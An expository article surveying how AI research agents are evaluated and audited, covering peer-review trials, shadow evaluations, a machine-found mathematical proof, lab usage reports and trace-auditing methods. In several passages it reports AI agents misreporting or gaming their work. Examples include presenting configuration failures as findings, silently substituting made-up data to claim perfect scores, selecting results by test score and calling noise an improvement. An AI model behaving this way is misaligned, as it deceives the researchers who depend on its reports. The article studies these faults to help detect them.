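A success rate of one in 15 may still be useful when a program can score the results. If an agent has a 1-in-15 chance of succeeding at a particular task, 30 independent attempts give it an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and the scoring program can identify which attempt worked. Without such a program, a scientist would have to read the 30 reports to find out.

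The program exists only because people had already decided what to measure. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and removed surveys, theory, analysis and papers with no objective score before choosing five. Tests of this type leave out the hard part of much research, which is deciding what evidence would settle the question.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

Peer review can judge a paper that has no single score. The best-known trial involved The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners in Britain and Canada. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March, describe how it works:

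1. A language model builds up an archive of ideas within a given field of machine learning, each with a rationale and a plan for experiments. It searches the literature and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work.
2. The system writes and runs the code. Its more independent version starts from scratch and uses a tree search, which means that it tries several versions of an experiment and continues from the best. It progresses from a first investigation to tuning the settings, then to the main experiments, and finally to ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter.
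3. Using its notes and plots, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section. It also searches for papers to cite, over 20 rounds.
4. An "Automated Reviewer", made of five language-model reviews and a sixth step that combines them, scores the finished paper.

For the trial, the team gave the system the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage, which left three papers. They checked that the topic fitted, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the format was correct, but they did not edit anything. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were reviewing came from an AI, but not which ones.

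One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers fell short. Sakana AI says the successful paper scored higher than 55% of those written by people. It was remarkable in 2025 that a machine could produce such a paper. But the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

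Three attempts also leave a lot of room for luck. If each of *n* papers has an independent chance *p* of acceptance, then

P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 3, this is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. A system whose papers fail 70% of the time would therefore have a 66% chance of at least one success to report from three submissions. With ten submissions, the chance would be 97%.

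Inferring the system's ability from the result is just as hard. If each paper's chance of acceptance, *p*, is 0.3, the probability of exactly one acceptance in three is 44%. It is 24% if *p* is 0.1, and 19% if *p* is 0.7, the workshop's overall rate. The result is therefore about as consistent with a system whose papers are usually rejected as with one that matches the average author. Lu and colleagues reported both rejections and stated that they submitted to no other venue, which makes the calculation possible. If a developer publicizes only acceptances, readers can't do this calculation because they don't know *n*, the number of submissions.

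Human selection may also have raised *p*. Lu and colleagues reply that the same three papers would have existed without selection, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is true, but someone would still have had to find those three among the rest, and telling a promising result from a poor one is part of research.

Whether reviewers accept a paper depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

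Disagreement about a quarter of all papers affects a larger share of the accepted ones, because most of the agreement is about papers that both committees reject. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25. The first committee accepts, and the second rejects, half of those 25, or 12 or 13 papers. That is half of everything the first committee accepted, which matches the experiments' finding that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also have limited time, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line, so even a unanimous acceptance would not establish that the findings are correct.

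Another system, Zochi, met a higher standard in 2025 with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. But people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, so the paper is weaker evidence of what AI can do unaided.

Lu and colleagues also used their Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from the latest models approached workshop standard. The team considers the Automated Reviewer about as accurate as a human reviewer because both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, counting only papers too recent for the Automated Reviewer to have seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would reject.

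The averages are equal, but the Automated Reviewer and human reviewers make opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer would accept 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers at NeurIPS. Human reviewers rejected far more of the papers that deserved to be accepted. A lenient reviewer can still detect that papers are improving, so the upward trend may well be real. The claim that they are close to acceptable is less certain, because it depends on the reviewer's threshold for acceptance.

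### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method in August 2026. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online yet, and the graders know the question better than a hurried reviewer would because they have spent months on it.

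The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data have drifted away from the kind previously given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of model credits, a further allowance for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and request more readable versions of papers that were close to incomprehensible.

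The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the TabPFN paper 1, a "Strong Reject". Engineering was not the problem. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments by themselves, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their first hypotheses even resembled the authors' own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses did not work at once, and the logs show five recurring failures:

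- The agents misjudged what counts as good evidence. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Viet Nguyen, one of the TabPFN authors, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no useful signal existed.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. In some fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents reacted by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment.
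- They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than four days left, it settled on a paper about the negative result.
- They had little sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after yet another rejection from its own reviewer.
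- They lost track of instructions. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers broke the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN test with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It found a dataset in which a real shift had occurred, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. But its experiments were again too small, and it produced no new method either. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the first agent's failure.

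Two papers are a very small sample, which weakens these failures as evidence just as it weakens The AI Scientist's success. Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors put the chance of a "weak accept" or better at a median of 30%. An agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail both 49% of the time, so the two rejections hardly contradict that forecast. The way the agents failed is more persuasive, because they missed the standard by a wide margin and made similar mistakes on unrelated questions and with models from two companies.

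The graders were not blinded either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had each spent months on their own approach, and they were coauthors of the study. A sound but unfamiliar approach might have looked wrong to them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the AI reviewers, which had no competing work of their own, raised many of the same objections. Some differences can also be checked without inside knowledge, such as page counts and the number of figures in the main text, where the personas paper had none and the researchers' own paper had 15. Future tests would benefit from a few additional graders who are experts but have no paper on the question and do not know who wrote each paper.

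The setup may also have pushed the agents towards weak papers, because they had to produce a paper and had no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. A human researcher might have used the remaining days to look for something better, but might also have asked for another month.

Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on more papers, although Anthropic has limited what Fable 5 will do in advanced AI research. In earlier dry runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote even worse papers, so better models may well get better grades. The published grades are evidence of what AI could do in mid-2026 and should not be read as a forecast.

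### The Navier–Stokes proof

Agents have been far more successful with open problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

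∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**  and  ∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by density), ν its viscosity and **f** an outside force. In the first equation, the pressure, the friction within the fluid and the outside force determine how each bit of fluid accelerates. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The proof shows that, under a suitable smooth force, such a flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite.

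This result avoids the main weaknesses of peer review as evidence of ability. A computer has checked the proof, so its correctness does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. The agents could not have looked up the solution, because nobody had published one, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from. In November, Buckmaster and a colleague produced a version with no outside force, but they worked with a great deal of AI help, so it does not test whether AI can do research unaided.

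If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century, while each main run in the shadow evaluations had six days. But more resources alone would probably not have rescued the shadow evaluation papers, because the agents that wrote them left so much of their budget unused.

Mechanical checking helps explain why effort on this scale can pay off. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results already proved. If 10,000 agents attempt a difficult step and ten succeed, the checker accepts only those ten. A reviewer who accepted those ten and 1% of the failures would also accept about 100 bad proofs, so only about one in eleven accepted proofs would be correct.

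Checking also keeps errors from accumulating. If each step of a 200-step argument has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only a 13% chance. When a checker can locate the faulty steps, agents can repair them and then build on one another's results without rechecking them. Adding caveats, as the agents did in the shadow evaluations, does not close a gap in a formal proof.

A checker can't come up with the idea for a proof. It can reject a faulty step, but it doesn't suggest a better one or show whether an unfinished approach is worth continuing. The proof is therefore evidence against the view that agents cannot be original. Together with the shadow evaluations, it suggests that agents can have good ideas but are bad at recognizing them without outside feedback on which ones work. This is only a hypothesis, because the two tests also differed in field, budget and possibly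 the strength of the model.

People had also done important work in advance. The Clay Institute had spelled out what would count as a solution, so the agents did not have to decide what to ask or when the question was settled. A checker confirms only that the statement written in its formal language has been proved, so someone has to make sure that this statement expresses the original problem.

Mistakes get through when the argument is not fully formal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day.

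A model can also be much better at mathematics than at other research skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The same model did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave it some of the group's ordinary work.

### Everyday research work

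OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

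In the second report, published under the same main title on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish a task without intervention. According to The Rundown AI, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures are valuable because they come from real work, but they cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The success rate would rise if the models improved, but also if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Success varies greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and a failure rate of 75% for complex work on inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised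 the share of monitoring from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed over the period, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 23% to 46% reflects better models.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, though "helped to generate" does not specify how much of the thinking they did.

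Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. This estimate is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings and may include tasks where Claude had the sort of help that OpenAI's figure excludes.

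Epoch AI, which has no such model to sell, judges the work by the standard it expects of its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on tests of AI models on tasks such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a chart. This round of tests covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

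Although the models scored 65%, Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The score also overstates how much of the difficulty the models have overcome, because the criteria they meet tend to be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

GPT-6 Astra made a worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up who had not seen the settings might have believed it.

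The models did better on clearly defined work. Epoch had to remove one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The two models in the title top Epoch's index of general ability with about the same score, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do in a particular workplace. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

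In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. This study is the closest thing to a rerun of the shadow evaluations with current models. It found much the same weaknesses using different tasks and graders, which makes it less likely that Kirgis and colleagues were simply too harsh or unlucky in their choice of papers. However, the best model's average of 82% suggests that it now needs correcting less often. Someone still has to find what needs correcting, and the models would be unreliable help with that because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

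## Checking how the AI reached its result

An agent can solve a problem without knowing what caused it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated organisms, each with 20 genes, three outside signals, three visible traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene's activity and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault and, as a separate task, propose a change that would make the organism healthy. The genes had invented names, so knowledge of real biology was no help.

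Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but identified the fault in only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 and identified the fault in 7. The other five models in the study also cured more organisms than they diagnosed. This is possible because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without removing it. Someone who checked only the cures would give Opus 4.6 a perfect score and might then spend months studying the wrong gene.

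### How agents use evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses to identify ions, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls in between.

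To see how the agents reasoned, the team had a language model label each step of a trace as a hypothesis, evidence, a test, a judgement, an update or a commitment. The model then linked related steps in a graph. Suppose the agent with the waste water proposes silver, heats the tube, sees the solid dissolve and still answers silver. The graph would link the dissolving solid to the silver hypothesis as a contradiction, with no update after it. The team labelled 619 traces this way, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

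| Pattern in the graph | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and designs no test for it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after a result refutes it | 26% |
| It brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of these figures look worse than they are. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may have nothing to update, so the 71% includes some traces with no fault. An agent counts as ignoring evidence if it does so even once. That rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural domains, where less depends on interpreting results, and was 60% in the domains that require hypotheses. Untested hypotheses are more worrying because they were most common, at 63%, in the domains where testing matters most.

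Individual traces show the failures more clearly. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. Another noticed that its proposed structure would produce a different signal from the one in the measured spectrum, but submitted the structure anyway.

Success depended far more on the model than on the scaffold, but better models did not reason in a noticeably different way. They stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, yet their graphs had much the same shape. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps were enough to help with some procedures, but in the domains that require hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. They conclude that developers will have to train the reasoning itself.

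The three models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including some of its own. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels matched those of human annotators 95.7% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 92.6%. This is reassuring, but an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the results fitted the expert's own reading, which may explain some of the agreement. Science News noted that nobody had yet tried the benchmark on agents with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step.

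### Why evidence goes unused

Gogleva and colleagues studied somewhat newer models. Because they had built the organisms, they could work out what every possible experiment would have revealed. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms. Where an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions before giving a diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions.

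In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested that idea in three ways. All three results fitted the true fault better than they fitted G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments, still wrongly blamed G008, and then cured the organism.

To find the weak step, the team gave models records of earlier sessions with varying amounts of help. When a model was given two possible causes and the readings each predicted, it found the decisive experiment in the record and interpreted it correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When it had to work out the predictions itself, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%. So an agent that seems to ignore evidence may not have recognised it as evidence. A practical remedy is to make agents write down what each hypothesis predicts before they run an experiment, so that a person can check the predictions, some of which will be wrong.

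Agents were also poor at recognizing uninformative results. When two causes predicted readings that differed by less than the measurement noise, agents usually chose the cause whose prediction was closer to the actual reading. They correctly called the result uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases.

The same weakness can misdirect a whole project. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed 119 existing records of agents working on 12 tasks, including runs by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Two of the three sources of these records included the true result of each experiment. In a contest to train a language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements actually beat the best result so far. In a chip-design benchmark, the figure was 29%, compared with 31% for experiments on which the agent had given no verdict, so an agent's claim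 of improvement there was no evidence of a real one.

In the training contest, running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Agents mistook this noise for progress, and 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real.

### Success on repeated attempts

If an agent reaches right answers without a dependable method, its success should vary from one attempt to the next. With a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed is

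P(all *k* succeed) = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding all four times (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). A developer who reports the best of four attempts can therefore make the agent look excellent, even though a laboratory that needs four correct analyses is very unlikely to get them.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that in ion identification and structure determination, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. The agents were inconsistent on the same problem, so one correct answer was weak evidence that they would get it right again. By contrast, an agent that always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest would have an average success rate of 50% and the same 50% chance of four successes in a row on a randomly chosen problem.

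Repeating a task will not expose every fault, because an agent that misreads an instrument the same way each time will still produce consistent results.

### Four methodological faults

The way a system sets up and reports its experiments can also make its results misleading. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four faults of this kind in two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

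They invented a task so that neither system could have memorised the answers. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether to accept it. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. Because Luo and colleagues had made the data, they could set a separate trap for each fault:

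| Fault | Trap | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing benchmarks that flatter the method | Twenty datasets of varying difficulty, each listed with the best score so far | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist favoured easy ones |
| Data leakage: letting test data into development | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test data, so that an honest score should not exceed about 80% or 70% | Neither used the test data for training, but both sometimes switched to other data without saying so |
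| Misusing metrics | Two equally valid measures, one of which the wrong labels made look worse | Neither picked the flattering measure, but the order of the instructions affected the choice |
| Selecting results after the fact | Five candidate experiments with their test scores reversed | Both favoured candidates with high test scores |

The AI Scientist tended to choose easy datasets only when it had access to earlier scores. With the scores, 47% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% without them.

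The leakage trap also happened to expose three runs in which The AI Scientist reported a perfect score where no valid method should have exceeded about 80% or 70%. The code showed that the system had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. The finished papers did not always mention this, and when they didn't, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the score.

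The clearest fault was that the systems chose between experiments after seeing their test scores. A test set should be used once, at the end, on data that played no part in any decision. Luo and colleagues took five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. The AI Scientist had never chosen that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing the highest of several test scores favours methods that scored well by luck, so the chosen method will tend to do worse on new data than its test score suggests.

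Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could detect these faults. Half the projects for each fault contained it, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The model's accuracy was 51% when it was given only the finished paper, and 74% when it was also given the traces and code. Some faults were too rare to supply enough examples, so the team inserted them by hand, and an inserted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

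Even with all the records, the detector raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the flags for it would be correct. If the detector's errors on the four checks were independent, a project with no faults would have about a 77% chance of failing at least one. A flag from such a detector is therefore only a reason to read the code.

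The detector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and newer systems seem to do much better. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of every step, so that separate "audit agents" can inspect or rerun any part of the work. In tests with inserted errors, an audit agent reached an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that are real. People who worked with an audit agent found inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code.

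These tests come from the system's developers, and their inserted errors may have been easier to detect than those of Luo and colleagues. However, the audit agents also caught a real fault: DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The team found the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected research. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

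### What to demand and what to look for

Records are only useful if an auditor can find the relevant part. *AutoResearch AI* warns that a system can log all its prompts, tool calls and outputs and still be impossible to audit. The auditor also needs provenance, a record linking each statement in the report to the data, code or source behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) offers a checklist for following these links, and the studies above suggest where they are likely to break.

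| Record to demand | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The complete trace, including failed and abandoned runs | Hypotheses without tests, contrary results without a response, and experiments missing from the report |
| The code and its history of changes | Test data used in development, and parameters or methods that differ from those in the report |
| Raw data and outputs | Smaller or invented datasets, and numbers that do not match the report |
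| The rule by which the system chose which result to report | Any use of test scores |
| The cited papers | References that do not exist or do not support the claim |

The auditor should begin with the claims that matter most and identify the action that produced the evidence for each. Shi and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule, in which only the result of an executed action, not anything the agent writes, can support or refute a claim. For example, if an agent writes that it repeated a measurement five times, the log must contain five measurements.

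The automated version of the check flagged 10 of the 11 runs that a benchmark's auditors had found to be cheating. It missed one because the record did not include the script that prepared the training data. It also flagged 13 other runs. Some may be false alarms, but the auditors had ruled on only two kinds of cheating, and the check covers others too, such as repeating an experiment with different random seeds and keeping the best score.

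A log of actions alone is also incomplete. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 out of 1 for learning from its experiments, probably because its records omitted its reasoning. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish unrecorded reasoning from reasoning that never took place. An auditor should therefore ask for the written reasoning but not rely on it alone, since it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

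The amount of work in a trace is a poor guide to its quality. In the study by Gogleva and colleagues, sessions with more experiments than usual for the model led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. A better sign was whether the agent had tested the true cause in both directions, by raising and lowering the same gene. Agents that did so were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Some of them probably suspected the right gene already, so the test may not have caused all of their success. But an auditor can easily check whether an agent tested the cause it named in both directions.

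### Which analyses to rerun

Reading the records will not show whether a result holds up. For that, the auditor has to repeat some of the work, starting with what costs least:

1. Run the submitted code on the original data and compare the output with every number in the report.
2. Repeat the winning experiment and its comparison with new random seeds, to see whether the difference between them exceeds the noise.
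3. Evaluate the chosen method once on data that the system has never seen.
4. Run the agent again from the beginning, several times, and see how often it reaches the same conclusion.

Code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an automated auditor on scientific code for which scientists had supplied numerical tests. In a sample of 20 flags the auditor raised on code that had passed those tests, some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, and others to contradictory instructions or to tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. So at least some of these apparent false alarms deserved a closer look.

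Statistical results need a further check, because an agent can try many analyses in the time a person takes to run one. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is at most 0.05. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, when the rate should have been about 5%.

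An agent can produce such rates without fabricating anything. The best of 15 independent tests on pure noise will be significant 54% of the time, and the best of 41 will be 88% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen the tests after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues make use of the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then reset the agent, give it some of these samples, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected value is

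*p*_corrected = *p* · *a*₁ / (*p* · *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *a*₀)

where *a*₁ is how often the agent chooses that analysis on samples where it gives a *p*-value at least as low as the reported one, and *a*₀ is how often it does so on the others. Suppose the agent reported *p* = 0.03, and chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194) ≈ 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both, the *p*-value does not change.

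In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. On data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. So the need for a correction may depend on the model.

The method assumes that the agent's code does what the agent reports, so the auditor should check the code first. It also requires the instructions to stay fixed. If a scientist keeps rewording the request until the agent finds something, replaying the agent with the final wording will not reveal the earlier attempts.

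### Trying to refute the claim

An audit usually starts after the work is finished. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should look for errors earlier, by trying to refute their own claims before publication.

In one example, researchers gave two AI agents data from a 2017–2018 United States health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (*p* = 0.0006). The second found no evidence of a link (*p* = 0.855).

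The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. Still, either report would have looked convincing on its own, and a reader would not have known that the agent had received its conclusion in advance.

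Under Fa and Culjak's standard, a claim based on existing data is incomplete without the best attempt to refute it. The agent would have to propose other explanations, then run the checks most likely to expose a finding caused by a biased sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. Scientists have long known that they should do this but have often lacked the time. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute one just as easily. Fa and Culjak also want authors to submit a package that runs the whole analysis, so that reviewers can use their own agents to test it.

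An agent could satisfy this rule by choosing objections too weak to threaten its claim. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a study of how prior beliefs bias agents' analyses, discusses two older safeguards that leave less room for this. In preregistration, researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. In a multiverse analysis, they run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and show the full range of outcomes. For vitamin D, a multiverse analysis would show whether the link appears under most combinations or only a few.

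Even a link that survived all of them would not prove that vitamin D protects against depression. People with depression may spend less time outdoors and so make less vitamin D from sunlight. Fa and Culjak therefore insist that claims from existing data remain hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This is sensible for medicine, where a trial could compare people who receive vitamin D with people who do not. It would be too strict for much of astronomy, where nobody can run the experiment and researchers have to rely on new observations instead.

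### Audited exploration

Agents could also record their beliefs as they work, so that each result affects what they do next. They do not seem to do this on their own. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose a protocol that ties every change of belief to specific evidence.

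Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, took this further in November with a scaffold called EpiCompass. It keeps a tree of hypotheses and works as follows:

1. The agent writes each hypothesis as a formula or program that predicts the outcome of an experiment.
2. After every experiment, the scaffold compares all the hypotheses with all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral.
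3. The model divides its belief among the hypotheses in the light of these marks.
4. When it needs a new hypothesis, it proposes four, guided by the conflicts that remain, and selects one for both its fit with the evidence and its novelty.
5. Before the agent's answer becomes final, it sees the whole tree again and can revise the answer, run more experiments or confirm it.

The second step addresses the weakness that Gogleva and colleagues found, because the formula, rather than the model, now produces each prediction.

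Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with a plain loop and with Popper, a method that runs tests designed to refute the agent's hypothesis before it submits. One benchmark asks for altered laws of physics, and another for the law that governs the speed of an enzyme reaction. The figures are the percentages of laws that each method recovered correctly:

| Model | Physics: plain loop | Physics: Popper | Physics: EpiCompass | Enzymes: plain loop | Enzymes: Popper | Enzymes: EpiCompass |
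|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
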